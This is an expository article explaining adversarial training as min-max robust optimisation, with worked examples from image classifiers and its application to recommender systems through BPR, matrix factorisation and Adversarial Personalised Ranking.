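# Adversarial training as robust optimisation, and its use in recommender systems

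## Recommenders, the attacks on them, and the idea of training against an attacker

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on samples, or with model parameters, that a real or simulated attacker has altered to raise the model's loss as far as a set limit allows. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training tries to lower it. Adversarial training is a form of robust optimisation, which means choosing the decision whose worst outcome over a stated set of possibilities is best. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s and from 2018 applied it to recommender systems, the programs that pick which products, films or posts a website shows to each user. Recommenders are targets for attack because anyone who can open an account can add to the data they learn from, and a place near the top of the list is worth money to the item's seller.

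### How a recommender learns from clicks

Few people rate what they buy, but online shops log what they click on and buy. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012), which introduced Bayesian Personalised Ranking, starts from the fact that such records contain only positive observations. A log shows that a customer bought a kettle, but not whether she dislikes the toaster she hasn't bought or may buy it next week. The usual practice was to label purchases 1 and everything else 0, then fit a model to the labels. But the items labelled 0 are the ones the model must later rank, and a model flexible enough to fit the labels perfectly would score them all 0, so it could not rank them.

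BPR instead trains on pairs of items. Each training sample is a triple of a user, an item she chose and an item she did not choose, and BPR assumes that she prefers the chosen item. This will sometimes be false, as with the toaster she buys next week, but it is a weaker assumption than labelling the unchosen item 0.

The recommender compares the two items by their scores, and the standard way to compute these is matrix factorisation (MF). MF represents every user and every item by an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. It scores an item for a user by the inner product of their embeddings, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the customer's embedding is (1, 2), the kettle's is (2, 1) and the toaster's is (1, 0.5), then the kettle scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 and the toaster scores 1×1 + 2×0.5 = 2. Real embeddings are longer, and nobody decides in advance what the entries mean.

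BPR then turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the customer prefers the kettle, using the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 at x = 0. The loss for the triple is

−ln σ(score of chosen item − score of unchosen item).

With a difference of 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The loss would be 0.69 if the two items tied and 2.13 if their scores were swapped. Training draws triples at random and shifts the three embeddings a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The shift is proportional to one minus the probability, so a pair in the wrong order moves the embeddings much more than a pair in the right order. The draws have to be random because there are too many triples to go through them all. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) uses the Gowalla data, a record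 of visits to places, in its experiments. The data's 1.25 million visits and 52,400 places make some 65 billion possible triples.

A second term in the loss penalises large embeddings. Without it, training could lower the loss simply by enlarging the embeddings. Doubling them all quadruples every score difference, which reduces the loss on every correctly ordered pair but leaves each user's ranking unchanged.

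### Scoring a ranked list

Once trained, the recommender ranks the items a user has not yet chosen by their scores and shows the top k. To test the list, evaluators usually hide one item from each user's history, often the latest, train on the rest and check where the hidden item ranks. The hit ratio at k is 1 if the hidden item is in the top k and 0 otherwise. NDCG at k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on its position. *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) gives it as log 2 / log(i + 1) when the hidden item is at position i within the top k, and 0 otherwise. "Normalised" means divided by the score of the best possible list, but as *Neural Hybrid Recommender* (2019) points out, that score is 1 when there is one hidden item, so the division changes nothing.

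Suppose a recommender lists five items in the order mug, teapot, toaster, tray, blender, and the hidden item is the toaster. The hit ratio at 5 is 1 because the toaster is on the list, and NDCG at 5 is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 because it is third. NDCG would be 1 if the toaster were first, 0.63 if it were second and 0.39 if it were fifth. If it were sixth, both scores would be 0. Papers report the average of each score over all users.

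If a seller forces his own corkscrew to the top of that list, the toaster slips to fourth, the hit ratio stays at 1 and NDCG falls only to 0.43. Both scores measure how well the list serves genuine users, and a promoted item barely changes them. To measure the promotion, an evaluator has to count separately how many genuine users find the corkscrew in their top k.

The reported figures also depend heavily on which items the hidden item is ranked against, so figures from two papers can't be compared without checking this. *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* ranks it against 999 random items, so random order would give a hit ratio at 10 of 1 per cent. He and colleagues rank it against everything the user has not already chosen, and cut the list at 100. On their Yelp data, with 25,815 businesses, random order would give a hit ratio at 100 of about 0.4 per cent.

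### Who attacks, and by what route

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute most targeted attacks to individual vendors who want to promote their own items or demote someone else's. They attribute untargeted attacks, which are meant to spoil recommendations for everybody, to the platform's competitors, who gain when its users become frustrated. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, use the field's terms "push" and "nuke" for promoting and demoting an item. They judge targeted attacks to be more common in practice, because disrupting a whole service demands more of the attacker, and say that researchers mostly use untargeted attacks to stress-test models.

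It is hard to establish how often this happens to deployed recommenders. *Robust Recommender System*, a 2023 survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues since extended to include papers from 2025, relies on press reports: the New York Times in 2018 on the sale of fake YouTube views, the BBC in the same year on false reviews that could affect £23 billion of British spending, and the Guardian in 2021 on more than 30 cases of political manipulation on Facebook. These reports are good evidence of a market in fake activity, but they don't show how much the fakes changed anyone's recommendations.

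Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user wants from what other users did. Cheng and colleagues note that such a method has no built-in way to tell a genuine user from a fake one, and that anyone's actions can change what others see. In *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020) argue that drawing on many users makes a prediction harder to overturn with one false record, but also means that an attack on one user can spread to that user's neighbours.

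The oldest way to attack a recommender is with fake users. The attacker registers accounts, has each one interact with the target item and with some other items as camouflage, and waits for the platform to train its model on these interactions. This is called a poisoning attack or, in the older literature, a shilling attack, and Cheng and colleagues date its study in recommenders to 2002. The attacker is constrained because accounts cost money, the platform's model and data are mostly hidden, and a crude pattern of interactions exposes the fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues also observe that an attacker normally cannot rewrite a genuine user's history.

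Other recommenders use pictures or text as well as identity numbers, which gives sellers a second way to attack, through the product photographs they supply. An evasion attack changes a trained model's inputs without touching its training. *Adversarial Training Towards Robust* (2018) studies an adversary that perturbs an item's image to make a recommender less accurate. This attack doesn't work against plain matrix factorisation, which doesn't use images. In practice, an evasion attack can also become a poisoning attack, since a doctored photograph stays in the catalogue and may well enter the next training run. Zhang and colleagues count tampering with item information among the attacks on training data, and they report that most robustness research on recommenders concerns the training phase. They say this is partly because collaborative filtering often can't handle a new user or item until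 the model is updated.

Much of the adversarial-training literature perturbs a recommender's embeddings instead of using either of these routes. He and colleagues wanted to do to a recommender what others had done to image classifiers, but a recommender's inputs are identity numbers. A picture of a kettle can be altered slightly and still show a kettle, whereas even a small change to a user number makes it refer to a different user, so they perturbed the embeddings. The worked example above shows why this can be so effective. If each item's embedding can move by a distance of 0.5, moving the kettle's directly against the customer's embedding lowers its score by 0.5 times the length of that embedding (2.24), to 2.88. Moving the toaster's the other way raises its score to 3.12, which puts it above the kettle. On the Gowalla data, He and colleagues compared random movements of the embeddings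 with movements chosen to raise the BPR loss, both with a limit of 0.4 on each embedding. The random movements lowered NDCG by 1.6 per cent and the chosen ones by 21.2 per cent.

No seller can do this, because the embeddings sit on the platform's own machines and outsiders cannot write to them. The nearest real case is a federated recommender, where users' devices do part of the training and send in gradients (the proposed changes to the parameters). Wang and colleagues describe attackers who upload poisoned gradients, but even these attackers influence the embeddings only through an aggregate and cannot set them at will. He and colleagues treated sensitivity to the perturbation as a sign of overfitting, because a model that has learned people's tastes properly should not perform much worse when its parameters shift a little.

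Perturbing embeddings resembles a real attack in one respect, since fake users also do their damage by shifting embeddings during training. But those shifts may not be small, and they may not point in the direction that raises the loss fastest, because the corkscrew seller wants one item to rank higher and doesn't care about the recommender's loss as such. Experiments therefore have to test whether protection against perturbed embeddings also protects against real attacks.

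### Training on the worst version of each sample

Adversarial training came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it in ways hardly visible to a person. They named such pictures adversarial examples and made a first attempt at mixing them into the training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search for each example with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Their best-known example is a picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after the change. The method was fast enough to make new adversarial examples throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in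 *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then wrote the procedure as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss and the defender trains the network to minimise that maximum. They connected it to work in robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Xiangnan He and colleagues brought adversarial training to recommenders the following year with Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), which adds to the BPR loss a second BPR loss computed on perturbed embeddings.

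Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data as found. Adversarial training first defines which changes an attacker may make to a sample, in most work any change no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. It then finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss and adjusts the model to lower the loss on the changed sample. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.20 on the data as found and 1.50 when every sample is at its worst, while another has 0.25 and 0.60. The first model is better under the ordinary objective, but the second is better if training counts only the worst case.

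Small changes can do this much harm because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model of n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If each input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by ε × m × n. The change in the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, which is large for a photograph, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

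Adding random noise to the training data gave little protection when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training got 89.4 per cent of the attacked digits wrong. Training with two kinds of random noise left the error at 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 per cent. Random changes largely cancel when they are added together, so even a great deal of noise rarely produces the one combination that misleads the model.

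Deldjoo and colleagues state the assumption behind robust optimisation, that any sample in the training data "can be a source for adversarial behavior". This is a rule for training, not a claim that every click is hostile, and it is useful because the defender does not have to know which samples are bad. Training treats every sample as potentially adversarial, including the honest ones, and Deldjoo and colleagues accept that the model loses some accuracy on clean data as a result. They add that the model is robust only against the type of attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues' guarantee is similarly limited to perturbations inside the allowed set.

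The assumption poses a further problem for recommenders because it covers only samples that are already in the data and that someone may have altered. A fake user adds new samples with no genuine originals nearby, so searching around existing clicks during training will not find them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining robustness over the training data as a whole. They call a recommender robust if its performance on test data changes by no more than a stated tolerance when the training data change by no more than a stated amount. This definition is closer to what a platform wants, but it is much harder to train for, because testing each candidate attack means training the model again.

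Perturbing values inside the model brings another complication. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples helped only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer of the network. Goodfellow and colleagues instead concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. When their networks' internal values had no upper limit, training made those values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. The same could happen with embeddings, which also have no upper limit.

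The other main defence is to find the fake users and remove them, or give their data less weight. Wang and colleagues divide the field into robust training and this kind of filtering. Filtering works well against attackers who follow a fixed pattern, which can be recognised once someone has worked it out, and less well against those who design their fake users to blend in.

Recommender surveys tend to group adversarial training with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, and the shared word "adversarial" causes a good deal of confusion. Deldjoo and colleagues cover both in one review of 74 articles because both rest on a min-max game. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into artificial samples, and a discriminator, which classifies samples as real or artificial. Training improves each network against the other. In the simplest version, set out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*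 (2017), one network's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in adversarial training. The two methods differ in purpose. The builder of a GAN usually wants the generator, and *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) shows that the game ideally ends with a generator whose output has the same distribution as the real data. In adversarial training, the attacker is a search procedure that the builder discards once the model is ready. Everything this attacker produces must also stay within a budget ε of a real sample or a current parameter, a limit that a GAN's generator doesn't have.

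*IRGAN* (2017) is the example most likely to mislead. It trains two retrieval models against each other in a minimax game, where one proposes items and the other judges them, but neither searches for the worst small change to anything. He and colleagues compared it with their own method on the same kind of matrix factorisation. GANs are also used to attack recommenders, and Cheng and colleagues list half a dozen attacks that generate convincing fake users this way.

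## The defence written as a zero-sum game

Deldjoo and colleagues write adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of the sum over samples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here x is a sample, y is its correct answer, θ stands for the model's parameters and f(x; θ) is the model's output. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to x before it reaches the model. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the δ that causes the largest loss on one sample, and the outer minimisation is the search for the θ that makes the sum of these losses as small as possible.

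The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε defines the allowed set, whose shape depends on the norm. The L2 norm is ordinary length, so the attacker can move the sample anywhere within a ball. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, so every coordinate can change by up to ε and the allowed set is a cube. Mądry and colleagues used the cube for images as a rough approximation of the changes a person wouldn't notice, and they wanted later work to find better approximations.

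The maximum is inside the sum, so each sample has its own attacker with a full budget. A single attacker controlling all the perturbations would choose the same ones, because each perturbation affects only its own term. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020) starts from that single attacker and arrives at the same sum. It also lets the budget vary between samples, with a budget of zero for an unperturbed sample, but the defender must then know the budgets.

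The game is zero-sum because the predictor tries to minimise the same loss that the attacker tries to maximise. The defender therefore doesn't need to guess what a real attacker wants. Someone with other aims, such as the corkscrew seller, cannot raise the loss further than an attacker who only tries to maximise it, provided he stays inside the allowed set. But this limit is of little use when the loss barely reflects the harm, as with a promoted item.

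In practice many defenders keep the ordinary loss and add the worst-case loss to it, multiplied by the adversarial weight λ. The previous section compared a model with losses of 0.20 on clean data and 1.50 in the worst case with another at 0.25 and 0.60. With λ = 0.05 the totals are 0.275 and 0.28, so the first model has a slightly lower combined loss. Raising λ to 0.5 changes the totals to 0.95 and 0.55, which makes the second model's loss much lower.

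### A linear model, where the worst case has a formula

For most models nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly, but for a linear classifier the solution takes one line. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's score for a sample be the inner product w·x. The margin, y times the score, is positive when the classifier is right, and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−margin), falls as the margin grows. BPR has the same form. Deldjoo and colleagues point out that it can be viewed as a classifier of triples, and its margin is then the chosen item's score minus the unchosen item's.

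Since the loss only falls as the margin rises, the attacker's best move is to lower the margin as far as possible. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y times w·δ, and the lowest value of this change under the budget is −ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the ordinary length of w if the budget limits the L2 norm of δ, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if it limits each coordinate.

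The weights w = (3, 4) give the sample x = (1, 0.5), with label +1, a clean margin of 3 + 2 = 5. With ε = 0.5 and an L2 limit, the attacker moves x directly against w, by (−0.3, −0.4). The length of w is 5, so the margin falls by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, to 2.5. If the limit applies to each coordinate instead, the attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.5. The absolute weights add up to 7, so the margin falls by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, to 1.5. The same ε lowers the margin more under the per-coordinate limit because the cube of allowed moves contains the L2 ball and extends beyond it at the corners. The difference grows with the number of coordinates.

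The worst-case loss of a linear model is therefore ln(1 + e^−(margin − ε‖w‖)), where ‖w‖ is the dual norm of the weights. The term ε‖w‖ replaces the attacker's perturbation and penalises large weights, much like the penalty on large embeddings in BPR, so robustness can act like regularisation.

The penalty is inside the loss, however, which changes its effect. Suppose training doubles all the weights. Under the L2 limit, the worst margin of the sample above rises from 2.5 to 5 and its worst-case loss falls from 0.08 to 0.01, so larger weights still help. For a sample with a clean margin of only 1, doubling moves the worst margin from −1.5 to −3 and raises the worst-case loss from 1.70 to 3.05. On clean data, doubling would have lowered the loss on both samples. Adversarial training therefore discourages larger weights only because of samples that the attacker can push across the decision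 boundary.

If the adversary can't push any samples across the boundary, the effect may disappear. Salehi and Hassibi study data that a linear classifier can separate, with L2 budgets. They prove that when every sample has the same budget, and that budget is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the nearest sample, adversarial training by gradient descent gives a boundary with the same final direction as ordinary training. Training converges very slowly, at a logarithmic rate, so two models that stop early may still differ. Unequal budgets change the final direction, because a sample with a larger budget must end up further from the boundary. In simulations with 100 samples, 40 per cent of them perturbed, the adversarially trained classifier generalised better than the ordinary one when the perturbations were large and about equally well when they were small.

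Adversarial training can therefore improve a model's accuracy on clean data simply by keeping its weights smaller, and such a gain is not evidence that the model is protected against attacks.

### Why it matters who moves first

In the formula, the predictor commits to θ first, and the attacker sees it before choosing δ. A small game shows how much this order can increase the predictor's loss. The predictor chooses a row, the attacker chooses a column, and the entry is the predictor's loss.

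| | Attacker plays left | Attacker plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor plays top | 0 | 1 |
| Predictor plays bottom | 1 | 0 |

If the predictor moves first, the attacker plays right against top and left against bottom, and the predictor loses 1. If the predictor moves second, it plays top against left and bottom against right, and loses 0. The min-max of the game is therefore 1 and the max-min is 0. Moving first can never be better than moving second, and in this game the gap between the two values is as wide as it could be.

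The gap disappears if the players can randomise. A predictor who tosses a fair coin to choose between top and bottom loses one half on average, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can also guarantee that the predictor loses one half on average by tossing a coin. The value of the game is therefore one half whichever player moves first, and the players can achieve it only by randomising.

A saddle point, also known as a pure Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) explains that, for a classifier, this means no other attack could fool it better and it is optimal against the current attack. The small game has no such pair. A classical condition for a saddle point is that the loss be convex in the predictor's choice and concave in the attacker's,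 over convex and bounded sets. With deep models, the loss is neither convex in the former nor concave in the latter. Mądry and colleagues, like much of the field, still call their formula a saddle point problem, although a saddle point need not exist.

Adversarial training does not need an equilibrium, because the smallest worst-case loss is well defined even if letting the attacker move first would give a different value. But training the two players in turns may never settle. In the small game, if the attacker plays left, the predictor's best reply is top. The attacker then switches to right, the predictor moves to bottom, the attacker returns to left, and the cycle repeats forever. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier,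 on data with both robust and non-robust features. This can happen even though the game in the paper has a unique pure equilibrium, at which the classifier is provably robust.

Randomising a classifier means keeping several models and drawing one for each query after the attacker has chosen his perturbation. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) reports that theoretical work in 2020 proved that such a mixture has a better worst-case guarantee than any single model against an attacker who does not randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise and proved that the duality gap then disappears and that approximate equilibria always exist. They also gave the first algorithms for learning a mixture that approximately attains the value of the game. General methods for finding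 mixed equilibria in continuous games are hard to apply here, partly because many of them assume that the players' choices are unlimited, whereas a budget limits the attacker's perturbation.

Someone who trains and deploys a single model gets none of this benefit and has the full disadvantage of moving first. It is right to assume that disadvantage against an evasion attack, where the attacker can study the finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker moves first, because the fake users act before the platform trains its model.

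### Searching for the worst perturbation

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that this step gives the exact worst case for linear and logistic regression when the change to each coordinate is limited. In the linear example, it produces the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5) and the worst margin of 1.5. A deep model is only roughly linear, and only near the sample, so a single long step can miss the worst case.

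Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. After each step the attacker recomputes the gradient, and if he has left the allowed set, he moves to the nearest point inside it. He usually starts from a random point in the set, because climbing from the sample can lead to a lower peak. Suppose the loss along one coordinate is 0.1δ + δ² − 0.5δ³, with δ between −1 and 1. The slope at δ = 0 is slightly positive, so both methods go right if they start there, and finish at 1, where the loss is 0.6. The loss at −1 is 1.4, and PGD reaches this higher peak from a random start almost half the time.

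The extra accuracy requires more computation, because each of the attacker's steps needs a gradient, which takes about as much work as an ordinary training update. Training against a seven-step attacker therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as training on clean data.

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that the extra computation was worthwhile. Theory doesn't guarantee that PGD comes close to the true worst case, so they first tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around a handful of pictures. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart and almost at right angles to each other, yet had very similar losses, and none reached a much higher loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do significantly better, but acknowledged that an isolated higher maximum could still exist.

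They then trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. The percentages below are for the larger of two networks, and the last column shows results under the 20-step attack.

| Training | Clean pictures | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
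| Against one-step attack | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Against PGD (7 steps) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The middle row shows that training and testing with the same attack can be misleading. That network classified pictures attacked with the one-step method better than clean ones, because the method makes such a narrow range of perturbations that the network could learn to recognise them. It classified none of the PGD-attacked pictures correctly. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step lands near where PGD does, so the one-step method can still be a reasonable choice. This matters for recommenders because the original APR uses a single step on the embeddings.

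On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the results were much better. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8 per cent of clean digits correctly, and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack tested, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training. Network size also mattered. A small network trained against PGD gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make it accurate.

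Mądry and colleagues concluded from these results that secure neural networks were "within reach". This was too hopeful for CIFAR10, where by 2023 the best of nine leading models on a public leaderboard still classified only about 71 per cent of attacked pictures correctly at the same perturbation budget. All such figures are upper limits on accuracy under attack, because other allowed perturbations might succeed where the tested attack failed.

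### Learning from the perturbation once it is found

After finding a perturbation, the trainer treats the altered sample as ordinary data and lowers the loss on it. This isn't obviously right, because the worst perturbation depends on θ and so changes with the model, and one might expect the gradient to account for that.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed. The allowed set must be closed and bounded, the loss must be differentiable in θ for every perturbation, and its gradient must vary continuously with both θ and the perturbation. There must also be exactly one worst perturbation. In the linear example under the L2 limit, the worst margin is w·x − 0.5‖w‖, whose gradient with respect to w is x − 0.5w/‖w‖ = (1, 0.5) − (0.3, 0.4) = (0.7, 0.1). Holding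 the perturbation at (−0.3, −0.4) gives the margin w·(0.7, 0.1), which has the same gradient.

Deep networks break these conditions in several ways. Many contain units whose output has a kink, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless, since training practically never lands on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general version of the theorem that covers such losses.

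That version still requires a true maximiser, but PGD finds only an approximate one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply", and justifies the method by its results. Using the wrong point can even stop training. If the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then at θ = 1 the worst case is δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. At δ = 0 the gradient is 0, so a trainer who used that point would leave θ unchanged. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the model at least improves against an attacker confined to that region.

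When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the theorem says that the slope of the worst-case loss in any direction is the largest of the slopes for those perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concluded that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre et al. (2023) gave a counterexample where such a step raises the worst-case loss however small the learning rate.

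An example with two perturbations tied for the highest loss shows why. Let their loss gradients with respect to two parameters be (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against the first gradient, in the direction (−1, −2), lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises. The original proof showed only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and assumed that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a tie it can rise in both directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in terms of robustness that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to another for the same sample.

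The remedy is to combine the gradients. In the example, their average is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses. Latorre et al. compute such a combination from several adversarial examples for each sample and call the result Danskin's Descent Direction. On CIFAR10, their method was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early in training. But PGD training did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation, both very common, and they say current theory cannot explain this.

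Part of the reason may be that errors of this kind cancel over several steps. After the step against (1, 2), the second perturbation is the worse one, so the next step goes against (1, −2), and together the two steps lower both losses. Subgradient methods work this way for convex losses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) sets out that the gradient at any maximiser is then a valid subgradient, even if a single step using it increases the worst-case loss. Deep networks lack that guarantee, so the evidence that the method works on them is experimental, such as the steady fall in adversarial loss that Mądry and colleagues recorded during training.

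### The objection that the players should not share a loss

People who train a classifier usually care about how often it is wrong. Classification error is either 0 or 1 for each sample, which gives no useful gradient, so adversarial training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. The smooth loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender forces the error down by lowering the loss. But the attacker can raise the loss without causing an error, because the bound can rise while the classifier's prediction stays correct.

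Their example has many classes, one of which is correct. With ten classes, suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, but its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and fails to cause an error, and a defender who trains on the attacker's choices never sees the second, which would have caused one.

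Robey and colleagues show that this can happen even in a simple linear classifier, which scores three classes as −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The point (0, −1) belongs to the first class, and the attacker can move it by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy moves the point straight up to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. Moving it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the point is misclassified as the third class, although the cross-entropy is slightly lower (0.92 against 0.97). The first attack fails because cross-entropy is the wrong objective, even though the attacker maximises it exactly.

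They therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises that class's score relative to the correct class's, then keeps the one with the largest difference. If the correct class still scores highest under that perturbation, no allowed perturbation can fool the model. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the perturbation the attacker found. The game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different quantities. The restored guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum for each wrong class, but with a deep network he must still search by gradient steps.

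Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR10 in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. Its clearest benefit is that it reduces robust overfitting, in which a model's robustness on test data peaks during training and then declines. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the accuracy of a network trained against ordinary PGD fell from 45.9 per cent at its best checkpoint to 39.5 per cent at the end of training. With the new method and the same number of attack steps in training, it fell only from 45.2 to 45.0 per cent. But the method offers almost no gain if the trainer keeps the best checkpoint. Under a stronger adaptive attack, the best checkpoints scored 44.4 per cent for ordinary PGD training and 44.3 per cent for the new method.

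The new attack can also be used to test a model's robustness. On the nine leaderboard models, it came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and ran about five times faster. An existing targeted attack with the same number of steps did at least as well on all nine, so the different objective wasn't needed to get that close. Training with the new attack takes considerably more computation than training with PGD, because it runs one attack for each wrong class.

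These results support the logical point better than the claim that ordinary adversarial training is ineffective. Cross-entropy can mislead the attacker, but in these experiments it seldom weakened the defence when training stopped early enough. The theory is also unsettled. Robey and colleagues report a dispute over whether any convex loss is a faithful surrogate for adversarial classification error, even in linear models. They also cite related work on two-class problems, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy and the defender has convergence guarantees.

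For a recommender trained with BPR, the objection applies to the whole ranked list rather than to single triples. The two items in a triple have only two possible orders, and the BPR loss rises exactly when the chosen item's lead over the other shrinks. The perturbation that maximises the loss on one triple is therefore also the one most likely to reverse its order, so the three-class example has no counterpart there. But the perturbations that raise the average loss over triples the most need not put a seller's item in the top ten. Giving the attacker a separate problem for every rival item, as Robey and colleagues do for every wrong class, would be hard to compute with tens of thousands of items.

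### One budget for every sample, or one for all of them

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within a stated distance of the observed data. The attacker therefore has one limit for the whole distribution and can perturb some samples more than others. In adversarial training, the same limit applies to each sample separately, so perturbing one sample less does not let the attacker perturb another more.

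The linear classifier with w = (3, 4) shows the difference between a per-sample limit and a shared budget. If ten samples each have a clean margin of 5, each lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary, because w has length 5. If the attacker can move each sample by at most 0.5, the worst-case margins are all 2.5 and the classifier makes no mistakes. If the attacker can instead move the samples by 0.5 on average, the total budget is 5. Moving a sample across the boundary takes slightly more than 1, so the attacker can move four across, and the classifier is wrong on 40 per cent of the data. The shared budget also allows every attack that the per-sample limit allows, because moves of at most 0.5 also average at most 0.5.

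In this example, distance means how far the samples have to move, which is called a Wasserstein distance. Limiting the maximum movement instead of the average gives back the rule that limits every sample, so adversarial training is a special case. Other distances lead to different attackers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how much probability two distributions assign to the same outcomes. Under this measure, the attacker cannot alter any sample and can only give more weight to those the model handles badly. Training against this attacker protects kinds of user who are rare in the data, but it does not protect against a doctored photograph.

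The every-sample rule is popular largely because it is easy to compute. Each sample's inner problem can be solved separately, so a trainer can attack a few samples at a time. With a shared budget, the best attack on one sample depends on how much the attacker could gain from all the others. A common solution is to replace the fixed budget with a penalty on each unit of movement, which makes the inner problems separate again. The trainer then has to choose the size of the penalty, and finds out only afterwards how large a budget it corresponds to.

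A limit on the whole distribution can also cover fake users, whom the every-sample rule misses. If 1 per cent of a platform's interactions come from fake users, the genuine distribution differs from the observed one by at most 1 per cent of its total probability, however strange the fakes look. A model that does well on every distribution within that distance therefore also does well on the genuine users. But the defender has to guess the share of fakes in advance and prepare for the loss of any 1 per cent of the data, including data from the genuine users with the most unusual tastes.

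## Training a recommender on perturbed embeddings, step by step

Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR) applies the min-max game to a recommender whose only inputs are ID numbers. A small change to an ID number has no meaning, so He and colleagues let the attacker perturb the embeddings instead.

### One embedding, many samples

Perturbing embeddings changes the assumption that an attacker may have altered any sample. In image training, each picture has its own perturbation, which affects only the loss on that picture. A user's embedding, however, enters every triple that includes her. The average user in the Gowalla data visited 23 of the 52,400 places, so her embedding appears in about 1.2 million triples, and moving it changes the loss on all of them. The assumption is therefore that the model's embedding of each user and each item, rather than each individual record, may be wrong by up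 to ε.

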